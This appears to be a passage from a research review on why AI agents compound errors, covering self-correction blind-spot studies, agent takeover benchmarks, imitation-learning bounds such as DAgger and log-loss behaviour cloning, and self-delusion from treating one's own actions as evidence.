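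Past errors do not always do harm. Duan and colleagues found that agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 56.8% of later errors, compared with about 52% of all the errors in the study. The rate was 76.0% when the later error was of the same type and 47.5% when it was not. The agents may have reused a fix that was still in their history, or some types of error may simply be easy to fix every time.

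### Do models overlook errors in their own output?

According to Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that language models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying sometimes made their answers worse. This dampened early hopes that an agent could simply check its own work. It also left open whether a model that fails to correct an error doesn't know the right answer or knows it but doesn't use it.

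Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates these cases by putting the same error in two places. Suppose the question is 1 + 1 and the wrong answer is 3. In one version, the wrong answer is the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. In the other, it is part of the user's message, and the model replies. A model that corrects the user and not itself must have known enough to make the correction. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as

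$$1 - \frac{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}.$$

The blind spot is 0 if the position of the error makes no difference and 1 if the model never recovers from an error in its own reply. On the easiest questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 42.7% when it was in the model's own reply. Its blind spot on those questions was therefore 1 − 0.427/0.997, or about 57%. Its average blind spot across all three sets of questions, which ranged from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics, was 41.4%.

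Fourteen open models without reasoning training had an average blind spot of 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The word contains no information about the mistake, so the models must already have been able to correct many of these errors but did not start doing so on their own.

Tsui attributes this to training data. In five widely used fine-tuning datasets, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on" that mark a change of mind. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 and 170 of them, respectively. Tsui then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of that kind, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. The model improved on mathematics questions even though nearly all the examples were about other subjects, so it seems to have learned to reconsider in general.

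Reasoning models already have that habit. Their blind spot was small, and some did slightly better with their own errors than with the user's. The 2023 result therefore describes models that had little practice at changing course in the middle of an answer. The problem may still persist as models improve. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, discusses an "Error Depth Hypothesis", which holds that stronger models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones are deeper and harder for the model to catch by checking its own work.

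The 64.5% figure applies to errors that Tsui planted. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and showed them to the models as someone else's. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This is a lower bound on how many errors the models could have caught, but it is far below 64.5%. Many natural errors probably survive because the model would not recognise them even in someone else's work.

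Agents also work differently from the models in this test. Tsui's models had to interrupt an answer they had already begun. An agent takes an action, receives a result in a new message, and starts a new response, so it has a chance to reconsider at every step. Tsui's design cannot separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

Song's own experiment is closer to testing an agent that reviews finished work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. The model then reviewed them, either in the session that had produced them or in a fresh one that contained only the finished piece. On a score that combines errors found with false alarms, a fresh session got 28.6% and a single review in the original session got 27.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. A second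 review in the original session did worse, at 21.7%. In every condition the model missed more than 70% of the errors. Hiding where the work came from didn't solve the problem, because the errors themselves were hard for the model to find. Song excluded one run after failing to verify its records, so the small differences deserve little weight.

### The damaged environment and the misleading history

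In the running-total task, the error is only in the text, so correcting the text fixes the problem. An agent's mistakes also change files, accounts and databases, and these changes can make a task harder even for an agent with no memory of the mistake.

Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes a test that partly separates the two. Letta, which builds tools for managing what agents remember, had the small model gpt-4o-mini attempt command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and kept its failed runs. Stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, then took over the machines in the state gpt-4o-mini had left them. The new agent got the damaged environment alone, the environment with a summary of the earlier actions, or the environment with a full record of them.

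The damaged environment alone lowered performance, adding the summary lowered it further, and the full history lowered it most. On average, the models completed 11.2% of the tasks after taking over, compared with 26.3% on Terminal-Bench from a clean start. Part of that gap comes from the choice of tasks, since the ones gpt-4o-mini failed are likely to be harder than the rest. The ranking of the models also changed. Claude 4 Sonnet was best from a clean start, with 34.8%, but third at recovery, where GPT-5 came first despite completing only 20.2% from a clean start.

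Letta did not test a misleading history in an undamaged environment, so the results do not show how much harm the history does by itself. The agents also inherited another model's mistakes and may have treated them differently from their own.

*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) describes an experiment that separately varies whether the agent's record is true and what state the environment is in. The main result is that removing an error from the history makes things worse if the error is still in the environment. The chat run suggests why. If someone had deleted the renaming from the agent's history, the account would still have been called "Alex Turner", and the agent would have had even less reason to check it.

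This result is compatible with Letta's finding that the full history was worst, because Letta compared having a record with having none, whereas the later experiment compares a true record with a false one. An agent may do better without 50 steps of someone else's bad reasoning and still need to know what those steps changed. The later result also limits what the running-total experiment can tell us about agents, because a clean history was always better in that experiment.

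### Which explanations hold for which models

For small models that do not think before they act, there is good evidence that the cause is inside the model. When researchers planted errors, accuracy fell. When they changed a number, the model carried it forward, and when they removed the text of a failed call, the repetition stopped. The ALFWorld replays show that these models could often still have recovered. Training helped Qwen3-8B on household tasks and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics questions, which suggests that they fail to recover at least partly because they have not learned to, and not because of a fixed limit.

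In reasoning models, self-conditioning disappeared in the running-total task, and the blind spot nearly disappeared in mathematics. If these were the main causes of failed recovery, reasoning models should be good at recovering. They are better at some parts of it, but the takeover tests by Hu and colleagues and Kraishan's comparison of sibling models show no general improvement.

For these stronger models, missing or late evidence and lasting damage to the environment remain plausible causes. Neither explains why an agent reads something that contradicts its premise and carries on, as agents did in the multi-agent runs. Thinking helps when the model works out the situation from scratch, and in the running-total task everything it needed was still in the messages. This is harder for an agent several steps past a mistake, because much of what it sees is the result of its own actions. It may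 take those results as confirmation that the premise was right.

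## How fast should errors compound, according to imitation-learning theory?

In the running-total experiment, errors in a model's history made new errors more likely. Imitation-learning theory studies how such errors affect performance over a whole task. Its classic result, from 2010, is that the gap between an imitator's performance and the expert's can grow with the square of the task's length. Researchers have since found conditions under which the gap does not grow with length, and others under which it grows exponentially.

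### The quadratic bound

The theory divides a task into $H$ steps, where $H$ is the horizon, not the history $H_{i-1}$ from the earlier formulas. At each step the student takes an action in some state and receives a penalty between 0 and 1. It has learned from an expert by behaviour cloning, but in the states the expert visits, it still picks a different action from the expert with average probability $\varepsilon$.

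Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost can grow quadratically once the student acts alone. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the result in this form:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + H^2\varepsilon$$

$J$ is the expected total cost of a run, $\pi$ is the student and $\pi^*$ is the expert.

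Until its first mistake, the student has acted as the expert would, so it is still in states the expert visits and the error rate $\varepsilon$ applies. The chance of at least one mistake in $H$ steps is therefore at most $H\varepsilon$. After a mistake, the student may be in a state unlike anything in its training data, and in the worst case it incurs the full cost at every remaining step. There are at most $H$ such steps, so the bound is $H\varepsilon \times H = H^2\varepsilon$.

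Suppose that $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $H = 100$, that a mistake is equally likely at every step, and that there is no way back. The student is lost at step $t$ if it has made a mistake at any step so far, which has probability $1 - 0.99^t$. The expected number of lost steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.99^t\right) = 100 - \frac{0.99\,(1-0.99^{100})}{0.01} \approx 37.$$

If each mistake cost only three steps, the student would make one mistake per run on average and lose 3 steps instead of 37.

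The quadratic growth is clearest on short tasks. With the same error rate and no way to recover, the student loses about 0.5 steps out of 10 and 2.0 out of 20, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. On long tasks the growth levels off, because the student cannot lose more steps than the task contains.

The bound allows a loss of 100 steps in this example, far more than 37. Ross and Bagnell's worst case, which Ross and colleagues quote, reaches that bound. Its formula fits a student that makes all its mistakes on the first step. An average error rate of 1% over 100 steps then means that the student gets the first step wrong in every run and loses all 100 steps. At the other extreme, a student that goes wrong at every step in one task out of 100, and never in the other 99, has the same average error rate but loses only one step per run on average. The same $\varepsilon$ can therefore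 mean a loss of 1, 37 or 100 steps, depending on where the mistakes fall.

### A chance of getting back on track

Agents do sometimes recover, and a simple model shows how much that is worth. Let the student be either on track or off track. When it is on track, it falls off with probability $\varepsilon$ per step. When it is off track, it gets back with probability $r$ per step. If $p_t$ is the probability of being off track at step $t$, then

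$$p_{t+1} = (1-r)\,p_t + \varepsilon\,(1-p_t).$$

Over a long run, $p_t$ settles at $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon+r)$, where the two flows balance. The table gives the results for runs that start on track with $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

| Chance $r$ of getting back, per step | Long-run share of time off track | Steps lost out of 100 | Steps lost out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 37.2 | 901 |
| 0.01 | 50% | 28.7 | 476 |
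| 0.1 | 9.1% | 8.4 | 90 |
| 1/3 | 2.9% | 2.9 | 29 |

With $r = 1/3$, the student takes three steps on average to get back, which matches the earlier figure of about 3 lost steps. The row with $r = 0.01$ matches a 2006 example of compounding error by Kääriäinen. The formula for that example, as Ross and colleagues report it, is the formula for this chain with $r = \varepsilon$.

As long as the chance of recovery $r$ is above zero, the loss eventually grows only linearly with the length of the task. The long-run share of time off track, $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon+r)$, depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so doubling the chance of recovery reduces it as much as halving the error rate does, which is the basic case for training agents to recover.

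Real agents find it harder to recover the longer they have been off track, whereas the chain keeps $r$ constant. In the tests by Bu and colleagues, agents finished far fewer tasks when they took over a run five steps after a mistake than when they took over immediately. We also can't estimate $r$ from the step labels that Rahman and colleagues collected, because a step can be correct on its own while the run is still heading for failure.

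### DAgger: asking the expert about the student's own states

Behaviour cloning leaves $r$ to chance, because the expert never shows how to get back from a state it never enters. Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. The expert does the task several times, and a first student learns from those runs by behaviour cloning.
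2. The student does the task itself, mistakes included.
3. The expert goes through the states that the student reached and names the action it would have taken in each.
4. The trainer adds these pairs of states and actions to all the earlier data and trains a new student on the whole collection.
5. After several more rounds of steps 2 to 4, the trainer keeps the student that does best in validation.

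The expert can also take some of the actions in early rounds, so that weak students don't fill the data with states that better ones would never reach. Ross and colleagues found that the simple form often works best. They tested DAgger on a racing game and Super Mario Bros. Roboticists and developers of language agents have since adapted it.

With DAgger, the expert would have labeled the point in the chat run where the agent's account was called "Alex Turner" with the right next action. That action, presumably changing the name back, would have become a training example.

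The guarantee for DAgger depends on recoverability, the most that a single wrong action can cost if the expert acts from then on. In symbols,

$$u = \max_{s,\,a,\,t}\left[\,Q_t(s,a) - Q_t(s,\pi^*(s))\,\right],$$

where $Q_t(s,a)$ is the expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$ and then letting the expert finish. If a student has error rate $\varepsilon$ in the states that it reaches itself, then

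$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uH\varepsilon.$$

The proof compares runs in which the student takes the first $k$ steps and the expert takes the rest. The expert takes every step when $k = 0$, and the student does when $k = H$. Raising $k$ by one gives the student one more decision. The student chooses differently from the expert with some probability $\varepsilon_k$, and the damage is then at most $u$ because the expert takes over straight afterwards. Adding up the $H$ changes bounds the total damage by $u$ times the sum of the $\varepsilon_k$, which is $uH\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $H = 100$ and $u = 3$, the student loses at most 3 steps.

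This $\varepsilon$ is harder to keep low than the one in behaviour cloning, since every new student may wander into new states. DAgger handles this by training on all the data so far. Under the theorem's conditions, the average error over the rounds then stays close to that of the best single policy in hindsight, so at least one of the students must do well in the states it visited itself. Writing $\varepsilon_N$ for the average error of that best policy over $N$ rounds, Ross and colleagues prove that one of the students satisfies

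$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uH\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uH$. The last term is a constant that does not grow with $H$. This version of the theorem assumes unlimited runs per round and a training loss of a well-behaved (strongly convex) shape, which neural networks do not generally have.

### When there is no way back

If a wrong action ruins the rest of the task, $u$ can be as large as $H$. The DAgger bound is then $H^2\varepsilon$, the same as for behaviour cloning, and Ross and colleagues acknowledge that training on the student's own states brings no improvement in that case.

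Suppose an agent deletes the only copy of a file at step 20 of 100. DAgger collects the expert's actions for steps 21 to 100, but no action can restore the file, so those 80 labels don't help with this task. The agent needed the right action at step 20, in a state that the expert's demonstrations already cover. In the two-state chain, DAgger can raise the student's $r$ towards the expert's, but the student can't learn to recover when the environment makes the expert's $r$ zero.

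Recoverability, $u$, is also a maximum, so one irreversible action within reach makes it large, even if the student would hardly ever take that action. An agent with access to a command line can nearly always delete something important, so the formal guarantee is weak for such agents even if most of their mistakes are repairable. Dokme and colleagues demonstrated a fix for many of the errors they examined, and an expert's answers could still be valuable for those errors.

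### Copying without compounding

For more than a decade, the accepted picture was that behaviour cloning suffers quadratically from the horizon and that expert queries bring this down to linear growth when mistakes are recoverable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the gap largely disappears if the student minimises the log loss, the quantity $-\log \pi(a^*\mid\dots)$ that people already use to train language models. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the student's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

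$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of expert runs in the training data, $R$ is the largest total reward a run can earn, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the student could have learned. The horizon does not appear in the formula, but this depends on several assumptions.

- The student can represent the expert. Some setting of the student's parameters reproduces the expert's choices exactly.
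- The student uses the same parameters at every step, as a language model does for every token. If it had to learn a separate policy for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ would grow with $H$ and bring the horizon back in.
- The total reward has a limit $R$ that does not depend on the length of the task. A pass-or-fail check gives $R = 1$. If the agent can instead earn one point at every step, $R = H$ and the loss can grow linearly.
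- The expert is deterministic, so it always takes the same action in the same state. With an expert that chooses at random, the main part of the error shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, so the student needs many more demonstrations. The horizon still does not matter if $R$ is fixed.
- The training data contain complete expert runs, and training comes close to the lowest possible log loss on them.

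With the made-up values $R = 1$, $\log(2|\Pi|/\delta) = 100$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the student's success rate is at most 8 percentage points below the expert's, whether the runs have 50 steps or 500. A large neural network can express far too many policies for this calculation to be informative in practice, so the important part is how the bound depends on $H$.

This is consistent with the quadratic bound, which starts from an average error rate per step and must allow for the worst arrangement of mistakes. Foster and colleagues instead bound the probability that the student departs from the expert anywhere in a run. The student loses at most $R$ in a run where it departs, and nothing otherwise. In the earlier example, their bound would use the fact that 99% of runs contain no mistake, while the quadratic bound would use only the fact that 1% of steps are wrong.

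Foster and colleagues also proved that querying the expert does not always help. They constructed a task with two states, two actions and two possible expert policies, in which a wrong action loses at most one step's reward. On this task, no method can guarantee a loss below a constant times $H/n$, even if it can query the expert in any state it reaches. Behaviour cloning with log loss already achieves that rate without queries. This worst-case result rules out a general advantage for queries, but they may still help on particular tasks.

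One exception that Foster and colleagues describe bears on recovery. In a two-step task, the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule, but correcting a wrong first action at the second step is easy. A student that learns only from demonstrations has to master the complicated rule, while one that can query the expert can give up on getting the first action right and learn the correction, which takes only a handful of runs. Foster and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, but it shows that learning to recover can be much easier than learning to be right the first time.

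Foster and colleagues tested the main result by training students on tasks of adjustable length, scaling the rewards so that the total did not depend on length. Each student had the same network architecture as its expert, so it could represent the expert's behavior. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, with lengths from 50 to 500 steps, the loss was largely independent of length and even fell slightly in the game. In a simple driving task, the loss rose slightly with length. It grew more clearly in the task closest to language, in which a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. They attribute this growth to the expert's rule becoming more complex as the sequences get longer, and their rough measure of the expert network's complexity did increase. If that is right, longer tasks can be harder to copy because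 they require more skill, even if errors do not compound.

### Continuous actions

The log-loss result assumes that the student can match the expert's action exactly most of the time. A language model can do this because it chooses from a finite list of tokens, but a robot that sets the force in a joint will nearly always choose a slightly different value from the expert's.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, showed that such small differences can grow exponentially. They constructed control problems in which the student's error when acting is at least a constant times

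$$1.05^H \times (\text{its error on the expert's data}),$$

until the error reaches a fixed ceiling. The factor is about 131 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The problems look harmless. The expert is smooth and deterministic, and the system is stable, so the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both with the expert in control and with no control at all.

The difficulty is that the student can't tell which system it is controlling. It learns only from demonstrations, and these fit two different systems, each with its own expert. A policy that keeps one system stable while copying its expert can destabilise the other. In a simulation of this kind of system, doing nothing eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

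The theorem applies to students whose action is a smooth function of the current state, plus noise that does not depend on the state. Policies outside that class can do better, as can students whose demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system is unstable, no method can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case without further interaction. These results matter mainly for robots and do not carry over directly to agents that write tokens.

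### A student that cannot represent the expert

Language agents are more likely to violate the assumption that the student can represent the expert. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when this assumption fails, and they give distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student as an example.

They measure how far apart the student and the expert are with the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to whole runs and is zero if they are identical. Let $d$ be the distance of the best policy the student could possibly learn. Training with log loss may not find that policy. In some problems it produces a student whose distance is of the order of

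$$\min(1,\,Hd).$$

If $d = 0.001$, the trained student's distance is around 0.1 for 100 steps and around 1 for 1,000 steps, ignoring constant factors. At 1,000 steps, its runs have little in common with the expert's, although a much better student of the same size exists.

More demonstrations do not solve this problem, because the factor $H$ remains even with unlimited data. Rohatgi and colleagues also showed that the barrier extends beyond log loss. It can affect any method that adds up a separate loss for each token, including some that query the expert. The proof of this more general result relies on an extreme example, in which the student learns separate parameters for each step and the best student is almost perfect. A training objective that compares whole runs avoids the growth in principle, but it requires too much computation to use in practice.

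This explains how error can grow with the length of a run even when the student is trained as well as possible. The per-token loss measures how closely the student matches the expert in states the expert reached, and the student with the lowest loss does not always produce the best complete runs.

### An expert that makes mistakes

Teachers also make mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers a student that must match a good expert but observes only a noisy version of it. At each step, the noisy expert takes the good expert's action with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise draws one from another distribution. The student can represent the good expert, so the only problem is the noise.

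Learning from the noisy expert's runs can require a number of demonstrations proportional to

$$(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)},$$

which grows exponentially with the horizon. With 10% noise and 100 steps, only about one run in 38,000 contains no noise at all. Sriraman and colleagues prove that no offline method can avoid exponential growth in the worst case, even if the student knows exactly how much noise there is and what kind.

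If the student can query the expert, the number of runs it needs no longer grows exponentially with the horizon $H$. The student acts by itself and asks the noisy expert for an action in each state it reaches. Each answer comes from the good expert with probability $1-\eta$, whatever happened earlier in the run, so the student doesn't need a run in which every answer is good. If it knows the kind and amount of noise, the number of runs it needs grows no faster than $H^2$. If it doesn't, Sriraman and colleagues give a guarantee that does not depend on the horizon, provided that the good expert is deterministic and the noise is limited and spread over many actions.

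Sriraman and colleagues tested this with small models that had to add 31 numbers and give the remainder after division by 7, writing down the intermediate results. With a clean teacher, behaviour cloning learned fastest. When the teacher had a 20% chance of an error at each token, behaviour cloning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing. The researchers had also derived a version of on-policy distillation from their theory, in which the student always writes its most likely token while generating training runs. This version reached perfect accuracy with the same error-prone teacher.

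In this test, however, the noisy teacher cannot have taught the student to recover, because the teacher wrote only random tokens after its first error. Its answers were useful only while the run was still correct. Expert queries can therefore improve a student by helping it make fewer errors, without teaching it how to recover from them.

### Learning what actions are worth

A student may not need to copy the expert if it can learn how good each action is. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) studies students that can represent the expert's value function, which is the expected reward from taking an action and then letting the expert continue. This function can be much simpler than the expert's policy. For example, if the expert uses a complicated rule to choose among several equally good actions, a student that copies the expert has to learn that rule,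 but a student that learns the value function only has to give those actions the same score.

Viano and colleagues prove that a student with this ability can learn efficiently if it can query the expert in the states the student visits. The number of queries depends on the complexity of the value function, not the complexity of the expert's policy. They also prove that any offline method, which learns from demonstrations alone, may need a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states, even in a family of tasks with only two steps and two candidate value functions.

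In four simulated control tasks, students of different sizes learned to imitate an expert whose network had 64 units per layer. Behaviour cloning and DAgger worked well when the student was as large as the expert, but got worse as it shrank. The new method's performance declined much less, even when the student had two units per layer. The DAgger result is the most relevant to recovery, because it shows that asking the expert what to do in the student's own states did not make up for the student being too small to copy the answers.

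*Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) gives another reason not to expect too much from queries. It measures success by reverse KL divergence, which penalises a student for actions the teacher would be unlikely to take but does not require it to reproduce everything the teacher might do. The paper proves that even when the student cannot represent the teacher, the teacher's own runs can be as informative as the student's, if the trainer uses the right method and can see all the teacher's probabilities. If the trainer sees only the probability of the action taken, learning from the student's runs can require substantially more data.

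Common on-policy objectives can also select the wrong student policy. Liu and colleagues construct an example in which a bad policy often visits a state where a good policy would perform terribly, but which the good policy rarely reaches. If training starts with the bad policy, it collects data from that state. The good policy scores worse on those data, so training stays with the bad one. They propose giving less weight to states that the policy under evaluation would rarely reach.

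Training a student to recover from states it would not otherwise have met can therefore be harmful, because a student with limited capacity may give up accuracy on the normal path to handle them.

### Does a constant error rate doom long outputs?

According to a popular argument, compounding error is unavoidable for any model that writes one token at a time. If each token is wrong with probability $e$, the chance that an output of $m$ tokens contains no error is $(1-e)^m$. At an error rate of 0.1%, that chance is about 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.005% for 10,000. Rohatgi and colleagues cite Yann LeCun (2023) among those who have speculated that error accumulation is a fundamental limit.

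The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent. Suppose outputs of 1,000 tokens contain one error on average. If the errors are independent, about 37% of the outputs have none. If a tenth of the outputs contain ten errors each, the other 90% have none. Rahman and colleagues found that agents' wrong steps cluster, which suggests that the errors are not independent, whatever causes the clustering.

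It also assumes that every error is fatal. Many tokens that differ from the expert's are harmless, and an agent can correct some of the others later. In the two-state chain, if the error rate and the chance of recovery are constant, the agent spends a constant share of its time off track, however long the run. Self-conditioning increases that share by raising the error rate after a mistake, but it does not make every mistake permanent.

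Finally, the error rate of a token-predicting model is not fixed. Foster and colleagues showed that a student trained on longer expert runs can have the same chance of ever departing from the expert as one trained on shorter runs. This does not help an agent trained on short tasks and then given much longer ones.

The argument does hold for mistakes that the agent cannot undo. If every step carries at least some fixed chance of such a mistake, the chance of finishing the task shrinks exponentially as the task gets longer. The rate of these irreparable mistakes, rather than the rate of all mistakes, therefore limits how long an agent can work.

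### Which case fits a small agent copying a large one?

A small language agent that learns from a large one meets some of the conditions for imitation without compounding errors. It chooses from a finite set of tokens, so the exponential result for continuous actions does not apply directly. It also uses the same parameters for every token, and a pass-or-fail check limits its total reward to 1.

The most doubtful condition is that the student can represent the teacher. A student with far fewer parameters probably cannot reproduce all of the teacher's choices, especially on long tasks that need more knowledge and planning. The teacher is also imperfect and usually samples its tokens, so it is a somewhat noisy expert. This setting therefore most closely matches the case that Rohatgi and colleagues study, with some of the noise that Sriraman and colleagues describe.

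One experiment by Sriraman and colleagues comes close to this situation. They trained a 270-million-parameter model to solve school mathematics problems, using a related 1-billion-parameter model as the teacher. The teacher solved 59.89% of the test problems under normal sampling. Even with this "clean" teacher, every method that trained on the student's own outputs did substantially better than fine-tuning on the teacher's outputs. The student's limited size and the teacher's errors are both possible explanations, and the experiment does not separate them. The models also did not use tools or change anything outside their own text.

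The student's capacity is less likely to be the problem when student and teacher are the same size. Sriraman and colleagues point out that on-policy distillation often beats fine-tuning in that case too, for example when the teacher is a version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning. They suggest that noise explains this.

The theory gives little reason to expect that adding perfect demonstrations alone will stop the small agent's errors from growing with the length of the task. Training on the states the agent reaches by itself is more likely to work, but only if the teacher knows how to recover from them and the agent is large enough to learn how.

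## Can an agent mistake its own actions for evidence?

The bounds in the previous section depend on how often a student departs from its expert. They mostly assume that both see the same things, but an expert often knows something that the records of its work leave out. A student trained on those records correctly learns that the expert's actions are evidence of what the expert knew. When the student acts alone, the history contains its own guesses, and it treats them as if an informed expert had made them. It can adopt a false premise this way even if it predicts the expert as well as possible.

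### Two boxes

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion and explains it with an example. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A student learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

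The student learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. Now it has to choose for itself. It has no information about this pair of boxes, so it picks one at random, say box 1. Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize and $a$ the box the student opens. If the student counts its own action as evidence, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta=1\mid a=1)=\frac{1\times\frac12}{1\times\frac12+0\times\frac12}=1.$$

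The 1 is the probability that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is in box 1, and the 0 is the same probability when the prize is in box 2. The student is certain that the prize is in box 1 before it has looked inside, and it would have been just as certain about box 2 if it had chosen that box.

The correct calculation treats the action as an intervention, written $do(a=1)$. This means that the student chose the action without knowing $\theta$. It would have opened box 1 with probability ½ wherever the prize was, so

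$$P(\theta=1\mid do(a=1))=\frac{\frac12\times\frac12}{\frac12\times\frac12+\frac12\times\frac12}=\frac12.$$

The student can learn from what it finds in the box, but not from having opened it. More demonstrations of the same kind would not help, because the student already predicts the expert perfectly.

Something similar could happen in office work. In the records of competent employees, a message asking Alex for a file usually went to Alex because the sender had looked up the account first. A model trained on these records could take such a message in its own history as evidence that someone had checked the recipient. Nobody knows whether this happened in the chat run.

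### When a failure strengthens the belief

In the box example, the student discovers its mistake as soon as it sees the frog. Noisy feedback may not be enough to reveal a mistake. Ortega and colleagues also modelled a five-armed slot machine, a standard problem known as a bandit. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

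Suppose the student pulls arm 3 first and wins nothing. The best arm loses 25% of the time and any other arm 75%, so the loss divides the odds that arm 3 is the best by three. But if the student counts its pull as the expert's, the pull multiplies those odds by six, since the expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and any other arm 10%. The odds therefore double, and the student's belief that arm 3 is the best rises from 20% to 33%. Five losses in a row on arm 3 would raise it to 89%. If the student treats its pulls as interventions, the first loss lowers the belief to about 8% and five losses lower it to 0.1%.

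Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. When the student counted its actions as evidence, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. In one of these, it pulled that arm 19 times and won five times. When it treated its actions as interventions, it ended on the best arm in all three runs.

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) tested the same problem over 2,000 steps with many combinations of expert error and feedback noise. In some combinations, the student that learned only from the expert's records latched, meaning that it picked an arm at random and repeated it to the end, so it was right one time in five. A small change in either expert error or feedback noise could decide whether the student latched. The students were calculated exactly rather than trained as neural networks, so poor training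 cannot explain the result.

Surprisingly, learning from records worked over a wider range of feedback noise when the expert made more mistakes. The arithmetic above suggests why. If the expert pulled the best arm only 40% of the time, a pull would multiply the odds by 2.7 instead of 6, and a single loss would outweigh the pull.

### The remedy, and its likeness to DAgger

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that they call counterfactual teaching:

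1. The trainer sets up a situation and tells the expert the hidden fact, but not the student.
2. The student predicts the expert's next action and draws its own action from that prediction.
3. The expert names the action it would have taken, and training makes the student more likely to predict that action.
4. The student's own action goes into the history, the environment responds to it, and the next step begins.

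In the two-box example, the student would choose box 1 in many training runs. The expert would name box 1 in half of those runs and box 2 in the other half, so the student would learn that its own choice doesn't indicate where the prize is.

DAgger also collects an expert's answers in situations the student gets into, but it does so to prepare the student for unfamiliar states, so it helps less if the student already predicts the expert exactly. Ortega and colleagues point out that self-delusion persists however capable the student is and however many demonstrations it has. The expert's answers are therefore necessary to correct it.

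Recorded demonstrations cannot replace those answers. If the student's action differs from the recorded one, the record does not show what would have happened next. The trainer can't continue with another record that starts with the student's action, because the hidden fact may have been different in that run. Ortega and colleagues left open the problem of learning from records alone.

In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) show that a student can also lose the delusion by training on the outcomes of its own actions, with no expert present. They trained a small transformer on records of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game. The other five changed from game to game, and only the experts knew their correct settings. The trained model predicted that the padlock would open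 however it set those five. After further training on its own games, with failures marked, its measured delusion fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model had learned that it might be wrong, but its success rate hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because it still had no way of knowing the five changing settings.

Swamy and colleagues prove that if a student's history eventually reveals the hidden fact and its early mistakes are repairable, training on the student's own actions can bring its average performance up to the expert's in the long run. A student that learns only from records may keep performing worse because of its early mistakes. They also trained simulated robots to run at a target speed that only the expert knew. Behaviour cloning did worse when the student could see its last five steps than when it saw only the current one. DAgger showed no such sharp decline.

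### Causal confusion

A student can also misuse its history when nothing is hidden from it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from video showing the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, a rule that predicts the driver's behaviour very well. It drives badly on the road because the light is an effect of braking, not a reason to brake.

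Causal confusion occurs when an agent trained to imitate an expert relies on something that accompanies the expert's action instead of what caused it. The misleading cue is often the agent's own previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. An expert who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, so the agent can predict the expert's actions well by repeating the last one.

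Tests on the expert's records do not reveal the problem. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier study of driving in a realistic video game, which compared a policy given the car's past path with one that lacked it. The policy with the history predicted held-out demonstrations better, with a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99 (lower is better). But it drove only about half as far, needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions.

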